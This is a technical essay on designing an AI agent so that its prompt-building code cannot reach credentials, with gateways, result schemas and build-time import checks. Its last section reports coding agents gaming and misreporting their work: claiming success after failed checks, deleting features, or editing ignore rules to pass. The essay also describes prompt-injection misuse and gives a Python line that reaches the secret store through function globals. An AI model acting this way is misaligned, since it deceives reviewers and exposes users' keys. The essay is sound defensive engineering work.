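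The full version of PRISM needs the model's internal probabilities, which a commercial provider may not supply. In a smaller test of a version that used only the text, secrets still leaked in 1.4% of cases. Both versions act on what the model writes, so a secret that a tool has already put into the prompt still reaches the model provider.

### Credentials that users paste in

Training and filtering can help with credentials that never pass through the secret store, such as a billing key that a user pastes into the chat. No import boundary can keep these from the model, because the model-facing layer has to read the text that contains them.

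Kenney and colleagues recommend detecting and blocking credential patterns in chat input and offering the user a quick way to set up a connector instead. A filter that runs before the program builds the prompt can keep a recognisable key away from the model provider, which neither training nor PRISM can do. It will miss passwords that look like ordinary words, just as scanners missed many of the passwords in Claude Code's settings files. A stricter filter would catch more of these but also block more harmless strings, such as file fingerprints and long reference numbers.

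When the filter misses a credential, a well-trained model can still decline to repeat it and advise the user to revoke it. Leak rates differ widely between models, which suggests that training may matter. In AgentLeak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final answers and Mistral Large in 47.5%. But these models differ in many other ways, and none of the experiments compared the same model before and after training it to protect credentials.

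The effect of instructions varies too much for them to be the main protection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that prompting alone does not reliably change what models generate. It also finds no benchmark that measures leaks under realistic development conditions, so a team can't look up a leak rate for its own agent. Filters and careful models are useful for credentials that arrive unexpectedly, but they are a poor reason to give the model a key that the program could keep in the secret store.

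## Dividing the code so that the model-facing layer holds no secret

If a tool's schema has a parameter for a key, the program has to give the model that key. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* shows this mistake in a tool that sends push notifications. The fix is to delete the parameter and let the function that runs the tool fetch the key.

In Auth0's corrected example, the instructions, the schema and the function that reads the key still appear side by side. The key stays out of the prompt, but anyone who edits that code later could put it back with one line. That mistake is harder to make if the code that builds prompts is in a package that cannot import the code that reads keys.

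### Six packages and their imports

A Python package is a folder of source files from which other files can import code. The accounts agent has six.

| Package | What it does | What it imports |
|---|---|---|
| `app` | Starts the program and connects its parts | `agent`, `gateway` |
| `agent` | Builds prompts, reads the model's replies and returns tool results to it | `interfaces` |
| `interfaces` | Describes the operations, data types and error codes that other packages share | none of the others |
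| `gateway` | Checks each request and each result | `interfaces`, `connectors` |
| `connectors` | Calls outside services, with one module for each | `vault` |
| `vault` | Stores credentials and hands them to connectors | none of the others |

Here `agent` is the model-facing layer and `vault` is the secret store. The import boundary stops `agent` from importing `vault`, directly or through other packages, so `agent` also can't import `connectors` or `gateway`, which depend on `vault`.

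The ban on importing `gateway` applies even though that package stores no credentials and `agent` has to use it. When Python loads a module, it also loads everything the module imports, so a file in `agent` that imported `gateway` would load `connectors` and then `vault`. Code in `agent` could then reach `vault` through `gateway`. For example, `gateway.core.billing.vault.get("billing_readonly")` would return the billing key in the middle of the code that builds prompts. Few developers would write that by accident, but a rule that allowed this chain of imports would also have to allow careless uses of it, and a rule without exceptions is easier to check.

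So `agent` receives the gateway as an object, which `app` creates when the program starts:

```python
# app/main.py
from agent.loop import Agent
from gateway.core import Gateway

gateway = Gateway(grants={"billing_readonly": {"list_invoices"}})
Agent(gateway).run()
```

The `grants` argument lists the actions the gateway will carry out for each handle. The code in `agent` calls methods on whatever object `app` passes to it, a technique called dependency injection (unrelated to prompt injection). `interfaces` describes those methods so that a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched data types before the program runs, can confirm that they exist. Passing the object in also makes testing easier, because a test can supply a fake gateway that returns invented invoices and needs no credentials.

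Because `app` imports both sides, no import rule can protect it. `app` should only connect the parts and be short enough for a reviewer to read in full. If a developer builds prompts there, the boundary does not cover those prompts.

Next.js, a framework for building websites, supports a similar arrangement. Some of a site's code runs on the server and some in the visitor's browser. The documentation recommends that only one part of the server code, the data access layer, read the environment variables that contain secrets. A developer can also mark a module as server-only, and the build then fails if browser code imports it. This separation is stronger than the accounts agent's, because Next.js runs the two kinds of code in isolated module systems, while the agent's packages all share one process.

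### One call from start to finish

The model sees this description of the invoice tool:

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "List the unpaid invoices for one month.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account": {"type": "string", "enum": ["billing_readonly"]},
      "month": {"type": "string", "description": "For example 2026-03"}
    },
    "required": ["account", "month"],
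    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model-facing layer has no field for a credential, only an `account` field that takes a handle. The agents in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* copied live credentials from their context into new documents. If they had seen only handles, those documents would have contained handles instead of credentials.

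When the user asks for March's unpaid invoices, the model replies with the tool's name, the handle and the month. The code in `agent` passes these to the gateway's `call` method:

```python
# gateway/core.py (part)
def call(self, handle, action, args):
    if action not in self._grants.get(handle, set()):
        return failure(ErrorCode.NOT_ALLOWED)
    if not valid_args(action, args):
        return failure(ErrorCode.BAD_ARGUMENT)
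    try:
        rows = CONNECTORS[action](handle, **args)
        return [pick(row, RESULT_FIELDS[action]) for row in rows]
    except Exception as exc:
        return failure(code_for(exc))
```

The gateway first checks that the handle and action are a permitted pair, then that the arguments contain a valid month and nothing else. It can't rely on the tool schema for this, because the model may produce arguments that don't match it. If both checks pass, the gateway calls the billing connector:

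```python
# connectors/billing.py (part)
def list_invoices(handle, month):
    key = vault.get(handle)
    reply = requests.get(
        INVOICES_URL,
        params={"month": month, "status": "unpaid"},
        headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {key}"},
        timeout=10,
    )
    reply.raise_for_status()
    return reply.json()
```

The address is a constant in this file, so the model can't change where the key goes. Some designs instead let the agent write the whole request, then add the credential before sending it. McKerchar warns that a compromised agent could then direct the request and its credential to an attacker's server. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) avoids this by fixing the method, host and path in advance and checking the shape of the request body.

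When `list_invoices` returns, the variable `key` goes out of scope, but Python doesn't overwrite the memory, so a copy of the key may remain there for some time. The `reply` object also contains the request that produced it, including the headers, so the connector returns only the decoded body.

### Returning only listed fields

The billing service may send thirty fields for each invoice. The gateway builds a new record from four of them: the invoice number, customer name, amount and due date. This list of fields and their types is the result schema. It guards against a credential entering `agent` inside a returned value, which import rules don't catch. The Next.js documentation similarly warns about passing a whole database record to browser code, and recommends returning small objects with only the necessary fields.

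Returning only the fields named in a result schema is safer than removing fields that look sensitive and returning the rest. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, explains why. A mistake in a list of permitted things usually blocks something legitimate, and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, which nobody may notice in normal use. For example, if the billing service adds a field called `debug_request`, a filter that removes `password` and `token` will pass it to the model, but the result schema will drop it.

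A result schema controls which fields pass, but has less control over what they contain. The gateway can require an invoice number to match a strict pattern, but almost any text could be a customer's name. Some services return a signed download link, which is a credential because anyone who has it can open the file. The gateway should return the invoice number instead and fetch the file when the model asks for it. Leaving out the free-text notes field also removes one place where an attacker could hide a prompt injection.

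### When the call fails

Failed calls need the same treatment, because an exception's message may contain a full web address with the key in it. The gateway never copies that message. It maps the exception's type and any numeric status from the service to one of five codes.

| Code | Cause | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| `bad_argument` | An argument failed the gateway's check | Correct it and try again |
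| `not_allowed` | The gateway has no grant for this handle and action | Tell the user |
| `not_found` | The service has no such record | Check the details with the user |
| `try_later` | The service was busy or did not answer in time | Wait and try again |
| `service_failed` | Anything else | Report the failure and its reference number |

Each code comes with a short message that a developer wrote in advance. For `bad_argument`, the message can also include the name of the faulty argument, which the gateway takes from its own list.

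The gateway returns a code instead of raising a new exception. If it raised one inside the `except` block, Python would attach the original exception to it, and a log of the full trace could print both messages. For the same reason, the gateway doesn't pass the original exception to the logger. It logs the handle, the action, the exception's type, the status number and a random reference number, which it also returns to the model. Kenney and colleagues similarly recommend removing authorization headers and secrets in web addresses from logs, while keeping the connector's name, the decision to allow or refuse the call, and an identifier that links related records.

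### The model provider's own key

The model provider's API key is an awkward case because it must be in a header of every request but never in the body, which contains the prompt.

Auth0's example creates the provider's client, the library object that sends requests, in the same file as the model's standing instructions. The code supplies no key, so the library reads one from an environment variable and stores it in the client object. A debugging line that prints all of the client's attributes would print the key.

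In the accounts agent, `vault` stores the provider's key. The code in `agent` builds the messages and tool schemas and passes them to another gateway method, `ask_model`. The gateway passes them to a module in `connectors`, which fetches the key, puts it in the header and sends the request. The module returns only the model's text and tool requests. `agent` still controls what goes into the prompt, but it never has the client object or the key.

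That connector is the only module that handles both the prompt and the key. It should send the messages unchanged, and it can refuse to send a request if the key appears anywhere in the body. This check takes one line of code but would miss an encoded key. The `grants` list contains no handle for the provider's key, so the model can't ask a tool to use that key.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, the agent asks to use a model provider's key, called `OPENAI_API_KEY`, for POST requests to one path on one host, with a body in the format of a chat request. A broker, a separate process that holds the credentials, adds the key and rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies. Where the provider supports it, McKerchar recommends workload identity federation, in which the platform running the program confirms the program's identity and the program receives a temporary token. The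 token must also stay out of the prompt, but a leaked copy soon stops working.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The main arguments for this design are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle of least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage from an error and the amount of code to audit. Building a prompt doesn't require the billing key, so `agent` shouldn't have it. If the key turns up in a log, the search can start with `vault` and `connectors`, which may be a few hundred lines in a program of many thousands. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend keeping protective code small, because normal use rarely reveals an unwanted route to protected data, and someone has to look for it line by line.

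However, they don't count a feature as protection if it only prevents mistakes, and they warn against claiming that such features make a system secure. By that standard, the import boundary in a Python program is not protection, because hostile code can ignore it, but it still helps prevent mistakes.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a problem that the gateway could easily have. At Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, a compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

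The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the administrators, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy explains that checking for forbidden names would not have been a good fix, because the directory contained other sensitive files and new ones could appear at any time. The operating system's designers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

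The gateway also acts on names that others supply. Suppose it can use a second handle, `billing_admin`, for the finance director's sessions. Text in a malicious invoice could cause the model to send that handle while working for a junior clerk. If the gateway looked up any handle it received, it would cancel invoices for a clerk who has no right to cancel them.

Hardy's solution is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access an object. Instead of a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability that identified the file and authorised writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

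Anyone can type `billing_admin`, so a handle is not a capability. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces confused deputies largely to this separation between naming a thing and having authority over it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later proved that systems based on lists of permissions and systems based on capabilities are fundamentally different. The gateway object can still provide some of a capability's protection. If `app` creates a new gateway for each session and grants it only what that user may do, the clerk's gateway has no entry for `billing_admin`, and naming it returns `not_allowed`. A single gateway shared by all users would not provide this protection.

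In Python, the gateway object isn't a true capability, because code that has the object can access its internals. Members of a class are normally public, as Python's *Classes* explains. A developer can put two underscores before a name to hide it, but Imperial College London's *Advanced Lesson 2* shows that outside code can still reach the value under a slightly longer name. Code in `agent` could therefore change the gateway's grants or reach `vault` through the object.

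Some languages close these routes. *A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (Melicher, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes Wyvern, a language in which a module can use a sensitive module only if other code passes it in, as `app` passes in the gateway. In one example, a word processor has an extension from an outside developer that may write to the log but must not open files, though the logging module can. A reviewer has to check only that the extension doesn't import the file module and that none of the logger's methods return it. Melicher and colleagues proved that these checks suffice in Wyvern. They don't suffice in conventional languages, because global variables and features for inspecting a running program provide other routes, so the equivalent checks on the accounts agent can find mistakes but can't contain hostile code.

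### Using a credential without possessing it

The design prevents an attacker from stealing the credential but not from misusing it. Suppose an attacker controls everything the model writes, through a prompt injection that works every time. The attacker can make the model reveal its whole context, which includes the handle, the tool schemas and any invoices already there, but not the billing key. The attacker can also make the model call `list_invoices` for every month of the past ten years, and the gateway will execute each call because it is valid.

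Someone who steals the key can use it anywhere, for anything the billing service allows, while someone who controls only the model still has to work through the gateway, which limits the actions and arguments and records each call. Control of the model also ends when the agent stops, unless the injected text is still there the next time it runs.

Kenney and colleagues scored the main risks before and after adding a system that keeps credentials away from the agent, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a user pasting a secret into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for injection through material the agent reads, and only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many permissions. These are the researchers' own judgements about their employer's type of product, not measurements, but the order of the reductions is plausible because keeping a key secret doesn't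 reduce what it permits.

Limits on misuse have to come from elsewhere. A key named `billing_readonly` is read-only only if the billing service issued it that way. If the key can also cancel invoices, only the gateway's grants and the connector's fixed request stop the agent from cancelling them. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a person approve payments and deletions. Even read access can do harm if the agent also has an e-mail tool, because an attacker could get the agent to send the invoices out.

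*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested similar limits in a system where agents delegate work to one another. Four attacks, including a confused deputy and the reuse of a stolen token, succeeded against the default software. A broker of about 160 lines of Python blocked all four with ordinary checks and no model calls. An attacker who took over an agent completely could still use that agent's permissions. Four attacks in a test harness the researchers built themselves are modest evidence, but they show that the checks can be short.

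### What the division costs

Each new action needs a tool schema, a check on its arguments, a connector function and a list of result fields. For a tool that makes one web request, this may take several times as much code as the request itself. McKerchar notes that an agent with fixed tools can't improvise or explore an unfamiliar service, and suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections. The model also can't see a useful new field until someone adds it to the list of result fields. If the billing service adds a field that marks disputed invoices, the model may describe a disputed invoice as simply unpaid until the list is updated.

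Fixed error codes hide useful explanations. When Kenney and colleagues' connector put its key in the wrong place in a request to FRED, the service replied that the `api_key` variable was not set, which pointed to the cause. For the same mistake, the accounts agent would have returned `service_failed` and a reference number, and its log would have added only that the service had rejected the request with status 400. If the billing service rejects requests for months more than seven years ago and explains this in its error text, that rule won't reach the model either unless a developer adds it to the gateway's own check.

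Debugging takes longer because the log leaves out the request and the reply. A developer may have to reproduce the fault on a test system, with a credential that gives access to nothing important. Developers may be tempted to add a temporary line to the connector that prints the whole request. Many of the published skills leaked their tokens this way. The import boundary can't prevent this, because `connectors` is supposed to have the key.

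## Import checks at build time and what they prove

Python lets a developer write `import vault` in the code that builds prompts, so a team needs a build-time guard to enforce the import boundary. A build-time guard is an automatic check that fails the build or blocks the merge when someone breaks a rule. The import check only reads source files, so it needs no credentials, model or network connection.

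### Searching the import graph

In an import graph, each module is a node, and each import is an edge from the importing module to the one it imports. The build fails if a path of any length leads from a module in `agent` to a module in `connectors` or `vault`.

An import check needs to follow indirect imports as well as direct ones. Vercel's *forbidden-dependencies*, the documentation for a JavaScript checker, gives the example of a logging utility that imports a package containing a security key. Code elsewhere in the project that imports the logger depends on that package without importing it directly.

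A breadth-first search finds such paths. It starts from the modules in `agent`, visits everything they import, then everything those modules import, and so on:

```python
from collections import deque

def find_chain(imports, sources, forbidden):
    came_from = {module: None for module in sources}
    queue = deque(sources)
    while queue:
        module = queue.popleft()
        if module in forbidden:
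            chain = []
            while module is not None:
                chain.append(module)
                module = came_from[module]
            return chain[::-1]
        for target in imports.get(module, ()):
            if target not in came_from:
                came_from[target] = module
                queue.append(target)
    return None
```

The dictionary `came_from` records how the search first reached each module. When the search reaches a forbidden module, the function follows those records back to the start and returns the chain, which is one of the shortest. If the function returns `None`, the graph contains no path from the start to a forbidden module.

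Each module enters the queue at most once, and the search examines each import at most once, so a program with *V* modules and *E* imports takes O(*V* + *E*) time to search. With 2,000 modules and 15,000 imports, that is at most about 17,000 steps, which take a small fraction of a second. A single path is enough to fail the build. Listing every path could take far longer, because a chain with 30 successive points where it can go through either of two modules has 2<sup>30</sup> paths, more than a billion.

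### A formatting helper in the wrong place

In the accounts agent, `agent` imports only `interfaces`, which imports none of the other packages. The search visits these two packages and finds nothing forbidden, so the check passes.

Suppose a developer now wants the invoice type in `interfaces` to display amounts as "£1,240.00". A function in `gateway/core.py` already does this, so the developer adds one line to `interfaces/invoices.py`:

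```python
from gateway.core import format_amount
```

The function handles only numbers, and the program works as before. Nobody has edited a file in `agent`, and a reviewer who sees only the new line has little reason to think of credentials. But a search for `vault` now finds a chain of four imports:

```
agent.loop          -> interfaces.invoices
interfaces.invoices -> gateway.core
gateway.core        -> connectors.billing
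connectors.billing  -> vault
```

The developer can fix this by moving `format_amount` to a new file in `interfaces` that imports nothing, and having both packages import it from there.

Moving the function to its own file within `gateway`, such as `gateway/money.py`, would be riskier. That file might import nothing, but Python runs a package's `__init__.py` before loading any other file in the package. If `gateway/__init__.py` imports `gateway.core`, importing `gateway.money` still loads `vault`. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026), a study of bugs and vulnerabilities involving imports, recommends that security reviews cover this initialisation code. For the accounts agent, the simplest precaution is to put the whole of `gateway` on the forbidden list.

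### The rule in Import Linter

Import Linter is an open-source tool that compares a Python program's imports with a set of rules, which it calls contracts. This configuration describes the boundary:

```ini
[importlinter]
root_packages =
    app
    agent
    interfaces
    gateway
    connectors
    vault
include_external_packages = True

[importlinter:contract:no-credentials]
name = The model-facing layer cannot reach credentials
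type = forbidden
source_modules =
    agent
    interfaces
forbidden_modules =
    gateway
    connectors
    vault
```

Naming a package covers every module inside it. If `interfaces` is listed as a source, the check reports a bad import there even if no file in `agent` uses that part of `interfaces` yet. The command `lint-imports` runs the check and returns exit code 1 if the program breaks a contract, which is enough to fail a build, as platform-django-template's *Module Boundary Enforcement* explains.

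According to Import Linter's *Forbidden*, a contract of this type covers indirect imports by default, but a developer can set `allow_indirect_imports` to make it ignore them. With that setting, the contract above would still catch the formatting helper, because `interfaces` is one of its sources and imports `gateway` directly. A contract with only `agent` as a source would miss it. Ruff, a Python linter, has a simpler rule that bans named imports, but it doesn't follow indirect imports.

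With `include_external_packages` on, the graph also contains third-party packages and Python's standard library, so a contract can forbid `requests` or `subprocess`. But each external package is a single node, so a contract can forbid `django` but not `django.db.models`. Grimp's *Usage*, the documentation for the library that builds the graph, states that the graph leaves out any imports external packages make.

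This matters most when a team adds its own package. Suppose someone creates `reports`, which imports `vault`, and forgets to add `reports` to `root_packages`. Import Linter will treat `reports` as external and won't follow its imports, so `agent` can import `reports` and pass the check.

Exceptions go in a list called `ignore_imports`. Each entry names one import, such as `interfaces.invoices -> gateway.core`, and can include wildcards. Excusing that import would excuse every import chain that passes through it, including chains from modules not yet written. According to Import Linter's *Contract types*, an entry that matches no import causes an error by default, so obsolete exceptions don't accumulate unnoticed.

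Python programmers put imports that only type checkers need under `if TYPE_CHECKING:`. The condition is false when the program runs, so those imports never happen. Import Linter counts them unless the developer sets `exclude_type_checking_imports`. Grimp recognises the line only by its wording and doesn't check that `TYPE_CHECKING` comes from Python's `typing` module. With the option set, a program could therefore hide a real import by defining its own variable with that name and setting it to true. The accounts agent can leave the option off because `interfaces` contains all the types that `agent` needs.

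Other languages have similar checks. Vercel's tool has a fast rule for direct imports and a slower one that follows chains of imports, optionally into third-party packages. In Java, the testing library ArchUnit reads compiled classes and can check indirect dependencies, and the module system can make a package visible only to named modules. Go's compiler rejects an import of a package inside a folder called `internal` unless the importing code is under the parent of that `internal` folder. Moving `vault` to `connectors/internal/vault` would therefore stop `agent` from importing it directly. To catch indirect imports, a build script can use `go list -deps` to list every package that `agent` depends on and fail if `vault` is among them.

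### Unused secrets in web frameworks

For several years, web frameworks have used import checks to protect credentials, because a website's server code and browser code often share a repository. The server-only marker in Next.js is one such check. The SvelteKit and TanStack Start frameworks differ in how they handle browser code that imports a module with a secret but never uses the secret.

In an example from SvelteKit's *Server-only modules*, a web page imports a function called `add` from a utilities file that also re-exports a secret from a server-only module. The page uses only `add`, but SvelteKit still fails the build and prints the chain of imports, because the secret could end up in the code that the browser downloads. The check also covers imports whose path the program assembles from a variable.

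Putting a condition around the import doesn't help either. In the discussion of *feat: Consistent handling of environment variables*, the 2022 proposal that introduced the check, a user had written a function that imported the private settings only when it wasn't running in a browser, and the SvelteKit build failed. In reply, elliott-with-the-longest-name-on-github, who wrote the proposal, said that such code must be in a file that is certain to run only on the server.

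TanStack Start's import protection, which is still experimental, checks for forbidden imports after the build has removed unused code. TanStack's *Import Protection* explains that the build reports no violation if a forbidden import was removed along with that code. This is reasonable for a browser, which receives only the finished bundle, because a secret that isn't in the bundle can't leak from it. It also produces fewer false alarms. During development, when the framework doesn't remove unused code, it replaces a forbidden import with a dummy module and prints a warning. By default, it doesn't apply its file-name checks to third-party packages, because some of them have `.server.` or `.client.` in their file names for other reasons.

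SvelteKit's stricter rule suits the accounts agent better, because importing one function from a Python module runs the whole module and keeps the unused parts in memory. Importing `format_amount` would load `vault` even in a script that only previews prompts. If `vault` reads its keys when it loads, the script's memory would contain the billing key, and a crash report that lists local variables could include it.

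Python 3.15 adds lazy imports, which postpone loading a module until the program first uses it. Grimp 3.16 supports them, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A lazy import of `gateway` should still fail the check, since the code can load the module later.

A team could also disable SvelteKit's check by accident. SvelteKit turns the check off when the environment variable `TEST` is `true`, because unit-testing tools don't distinguish server code from browser code. If a build job sets this variable for its tests and leaves it set when building the site, the build will skip the check without showing an error. A team can test for this by adding a forbidden import and seeing whether the build fails.

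### What a pass depends on

A pass is reliable only if the graph has an edge for every import the program can perform at run time. Every chain of real imports is then also a path in the graph, so if the graph has no path from `agent` to `vault`, no chain of real imports connects them either. A path in the graph doesn't prove that `agent` can reach `vault` at run time, because the graph may include imports that never run. The check may therefore reject harmless code.

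Even a reliable pass covers only imports, not credentials inside the values that functions return.

The closest measurements of how often such graphs miss something are for call graphs, which show which functions call which others. *DyPyBench* (2024) compared static call graphs, built by reading the code, with the calls that 39 Python projects made while running their tests. The static graphs missed 51% of those calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites a case from OpenMRS, a medical-records system written in Java. OpenMRS's unit tests ran the vulnerable code behind 11 security alerts, although static analysis had classified the affected library as unused.

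Import graphs should be much more complete than call graphs, because an import statement normally contains the module's name, while a call such as `x.save()` could refer to many functions, depending on what `x` is. Most of the gaps in an import graph occur where code loads a module without naming it in an import statement.

**Computed imports.** Python can load a module whose name is in a variable:

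```python
formatter = importlib.import_module(settings["formatter"])
```

If the settings file names `gateway.core`, this line loads `vault`, but nothing in the source connects the two. Some tools guess at such imports by looking for text that resembles a module name. A participant in a support chat for Pants, a build tool, explains that this works if the name appears as text in the code, but not if the program reads it from a YAML settings file.

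The supplementary rule bans `importlib` and the built-in function `__import__` in `agent`. Code that has to choose between modules can import all of them normally and pick one from a dictionary, as the gateway does with its connectors. Every option then has an edge in the graph. ESLint Interlace, a set of JavaScript rules, recommends the same change, using a `switch` statement with a fixed path for each option. Code Pathfinder's *Non-literal Dynamic Import Detected* instead suggests checking the name against an allowlist, which limits what can load but doesn't add the missing edges to the graph.

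**Plugins.** A library can automatically load every installed package registered as its plugin. If `agent` uses such a library and one of the team's own plugins imports `vault`, Grimp misses the connection because the plugin is loaded by the library's code, which Grimp doesn't analyze. The team should turn off automatic discovery, have `app` import the plugins it needs by name, and pass them in. If the library has no setting for this, the build can compare the installed packages with an approved list.

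Import checks need to cover more than calls that load plugins. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* examined 20 bugs that involved dynamic modules or plugins. Ordinary top-level code in a module activated 13 of them, package initialisation four, and dynamic loading itself only three.

Some projects generate Python files during the build, for example from a description of a web service. The import check has to run after that step, or the new files won't be in the import graph.

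A team can also test the graph against a real run. This command starts a fresh Python process, loads the agent's main module and fails if any forbidden package has loaded as well:

```
python -c "import agent.loop, sys; sys.exit(any(
    m.split('.')[0] in {'gateway', 'connectors', 'vault'}
    for m in sys.modules))"
```

The runtime check catches computed imports and plugins that load at start-up, whatever code caused them. It misses imports inside functions that haven't run yet, which the static check would normally find, so it's worth running both. A full version of the runtime check would load every module in `agent`, not just one.

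### Routes that involve no import of the secret store

Other routes to a credential either bypass `vault` and `connectors` or use them without an import, so even a complete import graph would not show these routes. For most of them, a team can ban the obvious method within `agent`.

| Route | Example in `agent` | Supplementary rule | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | `os.environ["BILLING_KEY"]` | Ban `os` | A library that reads the variable itself |
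| Files | `open(".env").read()` | Ban `open` and `pathlib`, and read files through the gateway | A library with its own file-reading function |
| Subprocesses | `subprocess.run("printenv")` | Ban `subprocess`, `multiprocessing` and the process functions in `asyncio` | A library that starts other programs |
| Modules already in memory | `sys.modules["vault"]` | Ban `sys`, `gc` and `inspect` | `logging.sys.modules["vault"]` |
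| Objects that `app` passes in | `gateway.call.__globals__` | Ban access to other objects' private and double-underscore attributes | An attribute name assembled at run time |

A second Import Linter contract can enforce the bans on whole modules, with `agent` and `interfaces` as sources and the banned modules as targets. Python built-ins such as `open` and `__import__` need no import, so a linter that checks for names has to cover them. Ruff can also ban a single name such as `os.environ` if the team needs other parts of `os`.

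The bans on modules are practical only because Grimp doesn't follow imports inside the standard library. Python's `logging` module imports both `os` and `sys`, so if Grimp did follow them, almost every program would fail the check. Because Grimp doesn't follow them, the check misses `logging.os.environ`. But the rules are meant to catch accidents, and nobody is likely to write that by accident.

Removing a credential from the environment is better than banning code that reads environment variables, because a ban within `agent` doesn't stop a framework such as LangChain from reading them. If the team has to use environment variables, `vault` can read each key when the program starts and then delete it from `os.environ` so that libraries can't read it there later. On Linux, however, the original value may remain readable in `/proc/self/environ`.

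A secrets file is harder to hide. The operating system grants file access to a whole process, not to individual packages within it, so if `vault` can open the file, so can `agent`. A subprocess normally inherits the same access and a copy of the environment. If one of the agent's tools runs shell commands the model writes, banning `subprocess` in `agent` achieves little, because the tool starts the process for the model. The team can give that tool an empty environment, but the command can still read any file the program can.

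No rule suffices for the objects that `app` passes in. The model-facing layer needs the gateway object to do its work, and in Python this one line turns the object into the billing key:

```python
gateway.call.__globals__["CONNECTORS"]["list_invoices"].__globals__["vault"].get("billing_readonly")
```

Every Python function keeps a reference to the global names of the file that defined it. The line goes from the gateway's method to its table of connectors, then to the billing function, and then to `vault`, without importing anything. A linter can reject `__globals__`, but the same code could build that name from two strings and fetch it with `getattr`. To prevent this, the team has to move `vault` and `connectors` to another process.

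### Keeping the rules accurate

Import rules may not match the code even when they are first written. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined 184 dependency rules that projects had written into instruction files for coding agents. The code already broke 51 of them when they were written, and it later broke only four of the other 133. Some of the 51 described a design that the team was working towards, so not all of them were mistakes. Still, a written rule is poor evidence of what the code does, so a team should run the check on the day it adopts the rule.

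The study found few later breaks, but it looked at rules of all kinds, many of them about tidiness. A single break of the credential rule could put a live key in a prompt, so that rule is worth enforcing even if breaks are rare.

New packages need particular care, because a contract that lists forbidden sources doesn't cover a package nobody has listed. It's safer to list the packages that may reach `vault` and restrict everything else. Import Linter has had a contract type of this kind, called protected, since September 2025, according to Import Linter's *Release notes*, but it covers only direct imports. A short test with Grimp covers indirect ones too:

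```python
from pathlib import Path
import grimp

MAY_REACH_VAULT = {"app", "gateway", "connectors"}

def test_only_listed_packages_reach_vault():
    packages = [p.parent.name for p in Path("src").glob("*/__init__.py")]
    graph = grimp.build_graph(*packages)
    modules = graph.find_downstream_modules("vault", as_package=True)
    assert {m.split(".")[0] for m in modules} <= MAY_REACH_VAULT
```

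The test finds every package in the source folder, builds the import graph and collects all modules that import `vault`, directly or indirectly. If a new module, `reports`, is among them, the test fails until a developer adds it to the list, and a reviewer can question that change. The test would miss packages without an `__init__.py` file, which Python allows, so the build should require the file.

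Each exception should have an owner, a reason and a removal date, and none should contain a wildcard on the `agent` side. If developers keep asking for exceptions to the same import, the package layout probably needs to change. For example, several requests to import the formatting helper from `gateway` would show that it belongs in `interfaces`.

### When AI tools write the code

Coding agents seem prone to this kind of mistake. *ContextCov* (2026), which turns written instructions for coding agents into automatic checks, attributes violations of layer rules to agents optimising for the immediate task at the expense of the overall design. In its example from the VS Code editor, an agent puts a new utility in an upper layer when the project's rules require it in the lowest one. An agent asked to display amounts in pounds could easily import the existing function from `gateway`, and its change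 would pass every ordinary test.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes how OpenAI used import rules in a product of about a million lines. A small team built it in five months, and Codex, the company's programming agent, wrote all the code, including the tests and build configuration. Within each area of the product, code can depend only on certain layers in a fixed order. Connectors and authentication enter through a single interface called Providers, much as the accounts agent's connectors are reachable only through `gateway`. Custom linters and structural tests, also written by Codex, enforce these rules. When a check fails, its error message adds instructions for fixing the fault to the coding agent's context.

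Lopopolo considers such boundaries an early requirement for work with coding agents, though a human team might postpone them until it had hundreds of engineers. The account doesn't report how many violations the linters caught, how many they missed, or whether any credential leaked. It shows that a team can maintain strict import rules at this scale, but not how much the rules reduce leaks.

The import check should block the merge, even if most other checks don't. The team's repository has few blocking checks because agents produce changes so quickly that mistakes are easy to correct. That makes sense for an untidy function, which someone can fix the next day. But if a change sends a key to the model provider overnight, correcting the code doesn't retrieve the key.

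The check also has to run on a server that the coding agent doesn't control. *AgentLens* (2026) found unverifiable or overstated claims of validation in 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work. Some agents reported success after a check had explicitly failed, or without running the build. Socket's *arkgate* page describes an import checker for AI-written code. On the developer's own machine, ArkGate can stop several coding agents from saving a file with a forbidden import, but another tool or a direct edit can bypass it. Its developer guarantees that the rule is enforced only where the repository requires the check before every merge.

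Feedback from the check can help an agent repair its mistakes. *Fixed or Deleted? (2026)* tested three models of different sizes on rule violations, with and without findings from an external checker. The findings let cheaper agents repair violations. However, an agent may also remove a violation by deleting the feature that contains it. In the accounts agent, deleting the display of amounts would satisfy the import check, so the build also needs ordinary tests that fail if the feature disappears.

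An agent can also make a failing check pass by editing the rule. Adding one line to `ignore_imports` is often easier than moving a function, and a reviewer may mistake it for routine configuration among fifty edited files. The repository should require approval from a named person for any change to the contracts, the list of permitted packages, the tests that use it or the build job that runs them. ArkGate's documentation advises keeping changes to the rules file and changes to the product in separate pull requests (proposed code changes), which makes edits to the rules easier to notice.

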